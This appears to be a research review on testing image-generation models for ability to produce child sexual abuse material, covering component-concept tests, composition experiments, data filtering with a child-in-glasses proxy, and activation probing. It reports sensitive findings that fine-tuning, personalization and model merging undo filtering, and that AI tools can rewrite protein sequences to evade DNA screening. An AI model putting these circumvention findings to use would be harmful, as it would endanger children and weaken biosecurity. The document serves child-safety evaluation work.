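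The two rates can be far apart. In Kale and colleagues' tests with hair colour and glasses, the lowest rate without steering was 0.1%, which gives a Q of 2,995, and the highest rate with steering was 27%, which gives a Q of 10.

Safety training often widens the gap between what a model can do and what it does. Harding and Sharadin argue that when developers train a text model to refuse harmful requests, they mostly change how often it attempts the task, while its ability to succeed when it tries stays much the same. They recommend reporting both how often a model attempts a task and whether it can do it.

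A company that runs a closed image service needs both rates. If customers generate 10 million images a day and one in a million is forbidden, the service produces ten forbidden images a day even if nobody is trying to misuse it. The publisher of an open-weight model doesn't control how people prompt or adapt it, so the rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what an offender could do with the model.

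## Testing the component concepts separately

The simplest proxy test checks the component concepts of a forbidden image separately. For CSAM, the tester checks whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict adult nudity or sex. Both requests are usually lawful, and the tester can look at the results. If the model can do both, the tester presumes that it can also combine them.

This component rule comes from Thorn. Mithani reports a strong version of it, that any model that can draw a child and a nude adult can generate sexual pictures of children. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is more cautious. A footnote suggests the two tests as one option for companies that have to stay within the law. It says that passing both only "may indicate" a high propensity to produce CSAM, and only if the model is also good at composition.

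### The hidden premise

Written out as an argument, the strong form of the rule has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The model can depict children.
2. The model can depict adult sexual content.
3. A model that can depict two concepts separately can also depict them together.
4. Therefore, the model can produce CSAM.

The tester checks only the first two premises. The third usually goes unstated, and it isn't true of every pair of concepts. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) show in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* that a well-known image model can draw lizards and goldfish in new colours. When they asked it for a panda in an unusual colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead, even though it could draw pandas and colours separately.

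Offenders' choice of models seems to support the premise. A Thorn case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that issues guidance on AI, found that the models most popular in abuse communities were versions of a general image model further trained on adult sexual content. If the general model lacked only adult material, these versions presumably combined that material with what the model had already learned about children. But Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* notes that even models from well-intentioned developers can have CSAM in their training data. In a passage that The Blaze quoted from *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Stanford researcher David Thiel wrote that his group's earlier work had assumed models were combining two concepts, when some had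 trained on CSAM itself.

Nobody can tell from such a model's outputs how much it combined concepts and how much it learned directly. Small models give clearer evidence when researchers choose the training images themselves.

### Why composition can appear suddenly

Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on pictures of a single shape, which could be a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The 5,000 training pictures covered only four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property. The models received a short code instead of a caption, so they could not fail by misreading words. The researchers then asked the models for the missing combinations. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differs from every training picture in at least two properties.

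The researchers ran three classifiers on each generated picture, one for shape, one for colour and one for size. Each classifier output the probability that its property was right, and the researchers multiplied the three probabilities to score the whole picture.

The model learned the training combinations first. At around the 20th pass through the data, it began to get the colour right in unseen combinations one property away from the training set. It learned small blue triangles last, at around the 40th pass, when its score for them rose abruptly. Colour caused the delay, because the model drew rough shapes and sizes correctly from early on but kept colouring them red, the most common colour in training.

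The invented figures below show why a product can jump when its parts improve more steadily.

| Stage of training | Shape | Size | Colour | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

At the early stage, someone watching the average would think the model was more than halfway to drawing the right picture, but it almost never drew it.

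Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for the delay. Suppose a model needs n separate skills, and at each training step it has a probability p of acquiring any skill it still lacks. The probability that it has one particular skill after t steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, and the probability that it has all of them is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

If p is 0.05, the model has a 95% chance of having one skill after 59 steps, two skills after 72 and three after 80. Learning to combine skills therefore doesn't take much longer than learning a single skill, and each extra skill adds less delay than the one before. A developer who finds that a half-trained model can't combine two concepts has little assurance that the finished model won't be able to.

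The multiplication is partly built into the experiment, because the researchers defined the score as a product. They found that the model learned to draw combinations absent from its training data, and that its weakest skill determined when it did so. Their three probabilities also come from pictures in which the model was already attempting the combination, whereas a component test measures each skill alone. A model might draw one concept in 90% of attempts and another in 80%, yet never draw them together, as with the panda.

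If the skills work independently, multiplying their success rates gives a rough forecast of the combined rate. Success rates of 90% and 80% give a combined rate of 72%, and Q, the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success, is 3. If the developer filters the second concept until the model draws it only 1% of the time, the combined rate falls to 0.9% and Q rises to 332. A tester who tried the second concept 50 times would probably see no successes and record that the model could not draw it.

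Okawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of celebrities, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. The order of learning was broadly the same, with one exception that they attribute to the larger number of women in the data. They compare their small models to laboratory mice and warn against applying the results directly to large image generators.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

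A model may be able to combine two concepts some time before prompts for the combination work. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* using a "concept space", a chart in which each axis stands for one concept. If one axis is colour and the other is size, large red circles belong in one corner and small blue circles in the opposite corner. At intervals during training, the researchers asked the model for a particular kind of circle, measured the colour and size of what it drew, and plotted the result. The points form a path that shows which concept the model learns first.

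The model was trained on large red, large blue and small red circles, and asked for small blue ones. At first it drew something close to one of the training combinations, so the path headed for the wrong corner. It got only the concept with the stronger "concept signal" right, meaning the one whose change alters the picture more. When red and blue contrasted strongly and the sizes differed little, for example, it learned colour first. The path then turned sharply towards the correct corner.

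To find out what had happened at the turn, Park and colleagues tested copies of the model saved during training. With ordinary requests, some of their five runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and the others failed. Two other methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. One altered the model's activations, which requires access to its internals, and the other used the normal input but exaggerated the colour value. Neither method worked before the turn, so both probably brought out an ability the model already had.

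The researchers also took the part of a fully trained model that processes requests and put it into copies of the model from earlier in training. The altered copies responded correctly to ordinary requests if they came from about the point when the other two methods began to work, or later. Before the swap, these copies could already draw small blue circles but had not connected the request to the picture.

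More training does not always close this gap. In one test, the celebrity photographs used for training included no women wearing hats. Ordinary requests still didn't produce one after 2 million training steps, but changing the model's activations did. Poor captions also widen the gap. When the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the captions for red triangles, ordinary requests for a blue triangle failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while the exaggerated input worked after about 1,000.

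A model that fails to combine harmless concepts when prompted may still be able to combine them, so this failure is a poor reason to exempt it from the component rule. Component tests usually rely on prompts too, so a tester may conclude that a model can't draw adult nudity when it has only failed to connect the tester's words to what it learned. Tests of open-weight models should therefore include methods that need internal access, since anyone who can download the model can try them. Park and colleagues worked mostly with pictures 32 pixels wide and admit that real concepts have more complicated relations than colour and size. It remains uncertain how often large models have abilities that prompting doesn't reveal.

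### When composition fails

Researchers have since studied when composition fails. One factor is the training objective, the quantity a model is trained to improve. Diffusion models predict continuous values, such as the noise at each point of an image. Some other generators choose from a fixed list of image fragments, much as a text model chooses its next word. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained one model of each kind on four combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. When asked for an unsmiling blond man, a combination the training data lacked, the diffusion model drew a convincing one, while the other model drew a badly distorted face.

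They then changed one design feature at a time to find the cause. Neither the image compression method nor hiding parts of the image during training made a lasting difference. The large improvement came when they had the model predict continuous values instead of choosing from a list. Adding a continuous task to the list-based model's training recovered some of the lost ability. In a test on driving videos, the continuous model did better on unseen combinations of time of day and turning direction, by 161% on one and 207% on the other, although both models' scores were modest.

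Label quality also mattered. When Farid and colleagues randomly left out each property 10% of the time, the diffusion model failed on several unseen combinations. Composition became less reliable when they replaced exact values with broad categories, and it was least reliable when they did both. Web captions are usually both vague and incomplete, so a large model may compose less well than the experiments with perfect labels suggest. Large and varied training data may make up for some of this, but Farid and colleagues could not test that because nobody knows all the relevant properties in a web-scale dataset.

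Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that models learned more from many combinations with a few examples each than from a few combinations with many examples. A general image model has seen people of all kinds in a vast number of settings, which should help it combine concepts. The researchers also tested whether one failure causes others, by asking for a value outside the training range for one property and familiar values for the rest. The other properties mostly stayed accurate, unless the unfamiliar property was position. This partly supports multiplying the component rates, at least for simple shapes.

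Scenes with several objects are harder. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, point out that the earlier successes mainly involved a single object. On a standard benchmark, Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) scored above 80% on single-object tasks but often below 50% on tasks with several objects. They also trained their own models on computer-rendered spheres and cubes, and found that performance on withheld combinations collapsed as they withheld more of them. Giving objects the right colours was easiest, counting was harder, and spatial relations were hardest.

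Other work also finds limits to composition. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, surveyed research on negation, counting and spatial relations, and found that models which handle each of these alone fail badly when a prompt combines them. They argue that larger models won't solve the problem. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) found that standard diffusion models fail to extrapolate to new combinations of conditions, and that combining separate models works less well than using a single model trained on all the conditions.

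This gives little reassurance about CSAM. A picture of one figure with two attributes is closer to the colouring task, which models learn most easily, than to counting or spatial arrangement. A 40% success rate on a combination also looks poor in a research paper, but it gives a Q of only 6.

### Counting training images

A developer could also estimate whether a model knows a component by counting how often the component appears in the training data. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, tried to find the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training images a model needs to reproduce a concept recognisably. They studied individual people and artists' styles.

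The direct method would be to train many copies of a model, each with a different number of images of one person, which the study estimates would cost about $10 million for a single concept. Instead, the study used existing models and compared people who differed in how often they appeared in the training data. The study had four steps.

1. They chose 400 concepts in each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles.
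2. They estimated how many training images showed each concept, by searching the captions and checking the pictures with a classifier. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions named a concept actually showed it.
3. They generated 1,000 images of each concept and measured how closely these resembled the training images.
4. They put the concepts in order of frequency and used a statistical method to find the point at which resemblance jumped.

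The jump came at 112 to 527 images, depending on the group and the model. For celebrities, it came at 364 images in two of the models and 527 in the third. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time. For art styles, an expert agreed 95% of the time.

These numbers are tiny compared with the size of the training data. The first two models were trained on 2.3 billion captioned images, so 364 images is about one in 6 million. If 1% of a collection that size showed children, a filter that caught 99.9% of those images would still leave 23,000, more than 60 times the celebrity threshold.

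The comparison is rough, because recognising a particular face is a different task from drawing a broad category such as "child". A model may learn the category from many children's faces faster or slower than it learns one celebrity's likeness from repeated pictures. In Okawa and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to change the colour of a shape after about ten examples of large blue circles, but needed more to learn to change the shape. They suggest that a filter need not be perfect if it keeps a concept below its critical number of examples. That is reasonable in principle, but a developer would have to know the number for each concept, and it evidently varies a great deal.

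A count can also be badly wrong. One actress appeared to have 172 training images, well below the threshold, yet a model drew a fair likeness of her. Verma and colleagues found that captions often spelled her first name differently and that she actually had 12,349 images. Other people had more than enough images but were drawn poorly, sometimes because they rarely appeared alone. Only six of one woman's 706 images showed her by herself. The method also assumes that a model learns equally from every image of a concept, which the researchers doubt.

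Counting has a practical advantage over prompting because the developer can do it before training, without generating anything. But it requires the training data, which outside testers seldom have. It also doesn't account for what users add later. The thresholds apply to the original training on a huge mixed collection, and fine-tuning can teach a model a particular face from far fewer images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, list partial data cleaning as an open problem partly for this reason. They want formal guarantees about what a model can't produce, which an average threshold doesn't provide.

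### False alarms and misses

The component rule gives a false alarm when a model can draw both concepts but can't combine them. The panda is a harmless example. Research on training objectives suggests that generators that choose from a list of fragments would produce more false alarms than diffusion models. Nobody can lawfully measure how often these false alarms occur with CSAM.

A test can wrongly pass a model that seems to lack a component a user can easily supply. Filtering can leave a component too weak for a short test to detect. Even thorough filtering may not be enough, since models trained with most pictures of children removed could still draw a child wearing glasses. Users can also restore a missing component. Thorn reports that offenders merge models made to depict children with models made for adult pornography. A platform that tested each file alone might pass both, although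 the merged model has both components.

The rule can also miss a model trained directly on CSAM. Such a model doesn't need to combine separate concepts, so it might reproduce the abuse imagery it learned even if it does badly at ordinary pictures of adults. Component tests are therefore better suited to general-purpose models than to the small specialised adapters that hosting platforms have to screen.

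When the rule does raise an alarm, it doesn't show how serious the problem is. Thorn sorts models that can produce CSAM into three groups: those that produce it when a user explicitly asks, those that produce it by accident, and those that somebody has optimised to produce it. A model in any of the three could pass both component tests. Models in the accidental group also endanger the tester, who might ask for an ordinary picture of a child and receive an illegal one. A tester can reduce that risk by checking for adult content first and stopping if the model produces it without being asked.

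### What use is a rule that flags almost everything?

Most general image models can draw children, and many can draw nude adults, at least once someone has removed the safety filter. A rule that flags nearly all of these models does little to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose it flags 95% of the models that can produce CSAM and 90% of those that can't. If half of all models can produce it, a flag raises the probability that a particular model can from 50% to only 51%. A pass would be more informative, lowering the probability to 33%, but few models would pass.

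The best reply is that the rule was always more useful to developers than to inspectors, because a developer can change the result by keeping one component out of the training data. Thorn recommends that developers of open models do their best not to train on both depictions of children and adult sexual content. It asks them to state in the model card whether their data mixes the two and, if so, why. For models that make people in pictures look younger, it advises leaving out adult sexual content altogether. The possibility that a model could combine the concepts justifies these precautions, even if nobody knows how often a given model would do so.

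In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in its training datasets for images, video and audio. Creţu and colleagues report that many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, pledged to follow the advice on separation before anyone had assessed its effect. In a review of the first year of its principles, Thorn wrote that more companies needed to address composition.

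Separation has drawbacks. Thorn acknowledges that removing too much data can weaken a model at unrelated tasks, and that filters may work better for some groups than for others. A model trained without pictures of children could not illustrate a school textbook, so most developers would presumably rather remove the adult content. They would then have to decide whether that includes medical images, classical paintings and beach photographs, and cultures differ on what counts as adult content.

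Separation also protects a closed model better than an open one, because anyone who downloads an open model can train it on the missing component. Thorn claims only that separation makes misuse "more difficult". By the measure Creţu and colleagues proposed, the benefit depends on how long that extra training takes.

Kale and colleagues raise the possibility of a model that knows both concepts but can't combine them, which would avoid the drawbacks of removing either. Nobody has yet shown how to build one for image generation. If someone did, the two component tests would always flag it wrongly. The tester would have to measure the model's ability to combine concepts, a condition that is in Thorn's footnote but not in the popular version of the rule. The tester could lawfully do this only with harmless combinations.

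## Testing a harmless stand-in concept

Creţu and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind. They wanted to know whether a developer can stop an image model from producing CSAM by removing pictures of children from its training data. Their stand-in for CSAM was a child wearing glasses, which keeps "child" and replaces sexually explicit conduct with "wearing glasses". The experiment therefore tested an actual combination, which a component test does not.

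### Why glasses

CSAM has two components, children and sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children because "child" is easier to define, which makes the filter easier to build. An earlier team had gone further and trained a model without any pictures of people. They could not get it to draw a person at all, but few developers would want a model with that limitation.

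Creţu and colleagues counted anyone under 18 as a child, even if the person was painted or only partly visible, because a model might learn what children look like from images that a narrower filter missed.

The researchers chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer takes them for a child. Pictures of children in glasses raise no ethical concerns, so the researchers could show them to paid raters. They could also leave glasses in the training data, just as adult nudity would remain in the data of a developer who filtered out only children.

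### Finding the children

The filter can only remove the pictures of children that it detects. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detection methods on 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people, 1,675 of which showed a child. The pictures came from CC3M, a public collection of about 2.3 million web images with tidied captions.

Captions alone were a poor way to identify images of children. Searching them for the words "child" and "children" found 10.6% of the child images, and the best caption method, which used a language model, found 58.8%. The best method that looked only at the image found 87.9%. The best method overall combined an image model with a search of the captions for hundreds of words that can mean a child. It found 93.9%, but also flagged 35% of the images without children. Nearly two thirds of the images it flagged were false alarms.

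Many of these false alarms came from a word search that also matched parts of longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". When a close variant of the winning method searched for whole words instead, the false alarm rate fell from 32.4% to 15.6%, while the share of children found fell only from 94.0% to 92.1%. A developer might well prefer whole-word search, but Creţu and colleagues wanted the most thorough filter available, to give filtering its best chance.

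The second collection, LAION-Face, has 34.3 million web images, each with a detected face, and its captions are much rougher. The best method found 92.4% of child images, but running it on the whole collection would have taken almost 33 years and cost $23,400. The researchers instead used the CC3M filter, which found 87.3%.

Creţu and colleagues estimate that at least 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M after filtering, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. The filter also removed more than a quarter of each collection.

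### How the experiment worked

For each collection, the researchers trained one model on the full version and another on the filtered version. They used the same starting weights and the same order of images for both, so that differences in the output would come from the filtering. They trained only the denoising network. The text encoder was ready-made, as is usual in the industry. Nobody had filtered children out of its training data, so the filtered models may have received some information from it about how the word "child" relates to other words.

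They then tried to get pictures of a child wearing glasses in four ways:

- **Written prompts.** They used a fixed set of 900 requests, which needs no more access than an ordinary customer has.
- **Automated search.** A program revised a prompt repeatedly in response to the images it got back, again with only a customer's access.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the filtered model further on ordinary pictures of children, which usually requires the weights.
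- **Personalization.** They taught the model the face of one particular child, which usually also requires the weights. The three children were actors who had become famous after the collections were made, so the models didn't know them.

Creţu and colleagues recruited 1,135 raters online to judge the results. Each rater saw 12 images from a single experiment, and each image received about five ratings. For the personalized models, they used five people they knew, because they thought it wrong to send strangers recognisable images of children who had not agreed to it.

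### What filtering changed

The table gives Q, the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success, and the average age that raters gave the youngest person in the successful images.

| Model and method | Q, CC3M | Q, LAION-Face | Apparent age, CC3M | Apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, written prompts | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, written prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
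| Filtered, automated search | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered and fine-tuned, written prompts | baseline + 1 | same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Filtering made the pictures only slightly harder to get. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from the research centre where Creţu works, puts the extra effort at up to about ten queries, which implies a baseline of about two for CC3M. At a few seconds per image, the extra queries take about a minute.

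Filtering looks more effective when the same result is expressed as a success rate. A Q of 2 means at least 78% of attempts succeed, and a Q of 12 means 22% to 24% do, so filtering cut the success rate by more than two thirds. A company that runs a closed service might value that because customers who try once and give up would produce fewer of the images, but it would hardly slow down anyone who kept trying.

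The automated search helped less than its lower Q suggests. Each search generated up to 200 images, and the researchers then gave raters one that an image model had already classified as showing a child in glasses. A Q of 9 therefore means nine completed searches, and someone who wanted a single picture would get it faster with the written prompts. The reported Q also implies that raters agreed with the image model only 28% to 31% of the time for CC3M and 35% to 39% for LAION-Face, which suggests that software may not be a reliable replacement for human raters.

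Fine-tuning removed almost all of the protection. Afterwards, the CC3M model needed one more query than the unfiltered model, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra queries. Raters were still slightly less confident about the fine-tuned models' images, so some effect of filtering remained, but it was too small to stop anyone from generating the concept.

Filtering made no detectable difference to personalization. Raters were about as confident that they saw a child in glasses, and that it was the right child, whether or not the model had been filtered. With only 30 images for each model, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. But the result makes sense, because the user gives the filtered model the pictures of a child that it lacks. Offenders use personalization to target particular children, so filtering offers the least protection to the children who can be harmed most directly.

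Creţu and colleagues conclude that child filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. They expect even less protection in commercial models, because a filter of the same quality misses more images of children in a larger collection. They cite the lower Q for LAION-Face, a larger collection, as evidence. But the filter also missed about twice the share of child images in LAION-Face (12.7% against 6.1%), and all of that collection's pictures contain faces. Either difference could also explain the lower Q.

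### Side effects on mothers and playgrounds

Removing pictures of children from the training data also changes what a model learns about the other things in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues prompted each model for a "mother", a "woman" and a "playground", 50 times each.

The filtered LAION-Face model became much worse at drawing playgrounds, but the filtered CC3M model did not, probably because more than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, which left plenty of empty playgrounds. Mothers became easier for the CC3M model to draw, perhaps because a picture of a mother without a child is simpler. The mothers looked older after filtering, by about 12 years in the CC3M model's images and 9 in the LAION-Face model's. Koltermann reports that the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. The LAION-Face model also produced more paintings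 and other stylised images of both mothers and women. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

The usual measure of image quality, which compares a large batch of generated images with a large batch of real ones, mostly missed these changes. It showed a significant difference in only two of eight comparisons. A developer who relied on it could release a filtered model without noticing that the mothers in its images looked a decade older than before.

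The side effects could have come from the filters' false alarms, which removed many pictures of adults. To check, Creţu and colleagues trained two more models using filters with fewer false alarms. In the LAION-Face model, mothers no longer looked significantly older. In the CC3M model they still did, and the model also had more trouble drawing playgrounds, a problem the first filter had not caused. Some side effects therefore seem to come from removing the pictures of children themselves. A larger collection would probably make playgrounds easier to draw again, but the researchers expect the bias in mothers' appearance to remain, because the filter would still remove some kinds of pictures of mothers more often than others.

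### From glasses to CSAM

The experiment is good evidence about filtering because the filtered and unfiltered models differed only in their training data, people judged the images, and the researchers used about the best filter available to them. A developer who uses today's detectors to filter images of children out of the training data should expect the model to keep some ability to draw children, and a user can restore most of the lost ability by fine-tuning the model.

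The test with glasses is much weaker evidence of how often a model would produce CSAM. The images Creţu and colleagues used all contain faces, and any bodies shown are clothed. CSAM may show no face at all, and pose matters in it, which the test does not cover. The researchers accept that CSAM is more complex than a child in glasses and that a model's ability may differ between the two. They cannot check whether it does, because generating CSAM is illegal where they work.

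The figure of 12 queries shouldn't be applied to CSAM, because it could be too high or too low. Glasses change a small part of a face, which is presumably easier for a model than changing a whole body and its pose, so the same small models would probably have needed more queries for CSAM. A commercial model is far more skilled and would probably need fewer, and nobody knows which of these differences has the larger effect.

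The fine-tuning result transfers better to forbidden content. Creţu and colleagues restored the missing concept by fine-tuning the model on ordinary pictures of children without glasses, and the model added the glasses itself. An offender could restore the concept of children in the same way, whatever the other concept was, though it is uncertain whether the model would then combine the two as readily. Their separate experiment with a cartoon character that a model had never seen suggests that even a perfect filter would not prevent a concept from being restored this way.

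The experiment also tests only one version of the advice. To test the removal of adult sexual content instead, researchers would remove glasses from the training data and check whether the model could still generate a child wearing them. Glasses would be a poor stand-in for that test because software recognises them far more reliably than it recognises sexual content, so the test would overstate how well the filter works.

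### Had the models seen the combination before?

Many children wear glasses, and ordinary web collections include pictures of them. Before filtering, CC3M contained about 160,000 child images and LAION-Face about 4.1 million. If 2% of those children wore glasses or sunglasses, the unfiltered models were trained on about 3,200 such images from CC3M and 82,000 from LAION-Face, and the filtered models on about 200 and 10,000. The 2% is a guess, but the true share is certainly not zero.

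A model that draws a child in glasses may therefore be repeating a combination from its training data, so the experiment is weak evidence about composition. Kale and colleagues avoided this problem in their test with hair colour and glasses by withholding the combination from training, but they used much smaller models.

The researchers could have settled this with a third version of each collection that kept the children and the glasses but removed every picture of a child wearing glasses. If the model trained on that version did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, that would have shown that the model can combine the two. If it did much worse, children in glasses would be easy to generate mostly because such pictures are common, and a test for CSAM would need a rarer combination.

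### How young does the child have to look?

After filtering, the people in the successful images looked seven to eight years older on average, once the researchers adjusted for differences in style and quality. The unfiltered models generated children who looked about seven, while the filtered models generated teenagers who looked about fifteen.

The change in age makes little legal difference, although some American states impose heavier penalties when the child is younger. A sexual image of a fifteen-year-old is CSAM, and a developer can't call a model safe just because the children it draws are older. The change may matter to offenders, who vary in the ages they look for. If the aim is to make a model useless to them, it may be a benefit of filtering that Q leaves out.

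The benefit of filtering could be larger if only images of children who looked under 12 counted as successes. Suppose that only one in five of the filtered CC3M model's successes met this stricter definition. Its success rate would fall from 23% to 4.6%, and Q would rise from 12 to 64. The unfiltered model's Q would barely change, because most of its children already looked that young. Filtering would then force someone to make about 60 extra queries instead of ten, which would still take only minutes. Fine-tuning would also undo most of the benefit, since the fine-tuned models drew children only about three years older than the unfiltered ones did.

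The higher ages also make the results for the filtered models less certain. People find it hard to tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old, and many of the people in the filtered models' images presumably looked close to eighteen. If raters guessed two years too low on average, some of the images counted as successes showed adults. The same error would hardly affect how raters classified a picture of a seven-year-old.

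### Stand-ins for dangerous text and proteins

Medicine is the best recent stand-in for dangerous knowledge in a language model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to know whether filtering the training text could keep a model from learning dangerous things, such as how to make a biological weapon. They could not afford to train models large enough to have such abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping neighbouring subjects like biology. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing words and phrases worked far better. On medical text, the largest model filtered this way did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about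 one thirtieth when whole documents were removed. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and kept their performance in other subjects.

Medicine has some advantages over glasses as a stand-in. It is a large subject with published exams that settle which answers are correct, and it is close enough to biology that a biology test can show whether filtering damaged related knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, whereas Creţu and colleagues expect larger image models to get around a filter more easily. These don't necessarily conflict. Rathi and Radford compare each filtered model with unfiltered ones, and a larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart while still scoring higher than a smaller filtered model. Answering a medical question also takes many connected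 facts, while a few hundred pictures may be enough for a model to learn to draw a recognisable child. Medicine is therefore a reasonable stand-in for dangerous knowledge but a poor one for CSAM, where the danger is that a model combines two familiar concepts. Rathi and Radford also warn that their trend might reverse, because a much larger model could learn from the few examples that get past the filter or from examples in a user's prompt.

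Biologists have used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Earlier research had found that AI tools could rewrite such sequences so that the software might miss them, but it had not tested in a laboratory whether the rewritten proteins still worked. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) ran that test on the harmless stand-ins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Many of the rewritten proteins had the right predicted shape but did not necessarily keep their activity, and the tools could not reliably preserve activity while evading the screening. The finding is already dated because it covers only tools in common use in early 2024, according to a later abstract of the paper.

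The protein study tested harmless stand-in proteins and found that predicted shape was not a reliable substitute for measuring danger, though it had seemed a fair one. Image researchers could use a harmless concept in the same way, to check whether a score read from a model's internals matches what the model draws.

### Choosing a stand-in

A good stand-in should first respond to the defence as the forbidden output would. A child in glasses is a good choice because a filter that removes pictures of children removes the same pictures whichever concept is combined with the child. An adult in a hat would have been easier to study but would not have tested child filtering.

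The stand-in's ingredients should also be about as common in the training data as those of the forbidden output, and should appear together about as rarely. To test composition, the tester should remove the combination from the data altogether. Glasses, as a stand-in, do worst on these criteria.

The stand-in should resemble the forbidden concept in the kind and size of visual change it makes. Glasses alter part of a face, while CSAM involves the whole body and often a second person, and image models are much less reliable with several figures than with one. A child in a suit of armour might be a better choice, because armour changes the whole figure, the training data includes plenty of adults wearing it, and pictures of children wearing it are scarce enough to remove. However, a helmet would make the wearer's age hard to judge.

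A stand-in can also be too close to the forbidden concept. A test that involved children with little clothing would resemble the forbidden output more, but a single mistake by the model could create an illegal image. Testers should choose a concept that stays harmless even when the model gets it wrong, even though this weakens the analogy.

The unfiltered model must be able to produce the stand-in reliably, or the test cannot show whether filtering removed that ability. Rathi and Radford had to switch to a more educational text collection because their models otherwise had too little medical knowledge to test. Creţu and colleagues expect the same difficulty with more complex image concepts, which might need larger collections and therefore more money. A university group may have to choose between a realistic stand-in and one that its models can generate.

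Resemblance alone doesn't prove that a stand-in works, but testers can check whether results on it predict results on other tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which studies how much AI helps people do harm, proposes measuring how similar tasks are and then testing whether results on a safe task predict results on similar ones. It suggests that a stand-in should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks it was not fitted to before anyone applies it to a more distant and dangerous task. That is a low bar, since almost three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

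For image models, a tester could choose 20 harmless combinations involving children, some common and some rare, some changing the face and some the whole body. The tester would measure Q for ten of them before and after filtering, use the results to predict Q for the other ten, and generate images to see how far off the predictions were. If rarity and the size of the visual change predicted Q well, the tester could roughly estimate Q for a combination as rare and as complex as CSAM. If they didn't, a single result with glasses would deserve even less weight. Koltermann quotes Creţu as saying that the field needs "better proxies that model adversarial intents", and testing such a set would be a lawful way to start looking for them.

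## Reading a model's internal activations

A tester who has the weights can look for signs of the forbidden concept itself in the network's activations, instead of relying on a stand-in.

One layer can produce thousands of activations at every step, far too many for a person to interpret by eye. Researchers read them with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict some property of the model or its input. The most common kind is the linear probe. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a paper on how language models answer multiple-choice questions, credits it to Alain and Bengio and gives the formula

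ŷ = σ(w · r + b).

Here r is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −2, and b is 0.5. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, which σ converts to 0.73, so the probe gives a probability of 73%.

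To train the probe, researchers collect examples whose answers they already know, and a program adjusts w and b until the probe's outputs match those answers. The model doesn't change. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself, and its accuracy would then reveal little about the network. Even a simple probe can learn the wrong distinction. For instance, if all the examples of one class came from the same source, the probe might learn to detect the source instead of the class.

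### Gaussian probing, step by step

Gaussian probing is named after the bell-shaped distribution of the random noise it uses. Suriyakumar and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The method has five steps.

1. Load the adapter onto its base model.
2. Draw random noise, as if to start an ordinary picture, and leave the prompt empty.
3. Run the denoising network and record the activations at chosen layers at each of 30 steps.
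4. Repeat this with many draws of noise and average all the recordings.
5. Give the average to a linear classifier trained on adapters of known type.

The decoder never runs, so no picture appears. If hₜ(Δ, zᵢ) is the list of activations at step t when a model with adapter Δ starts from noise zᵢ, the average over N draws and T steps is

Ψ(Δ) = (1 / NT) × Σᵢ Σₜ hₜ(Δ, zᵢ).

With 1,024 draws and 30 steps, each number in Ψ is the average of 30,720 recordings.

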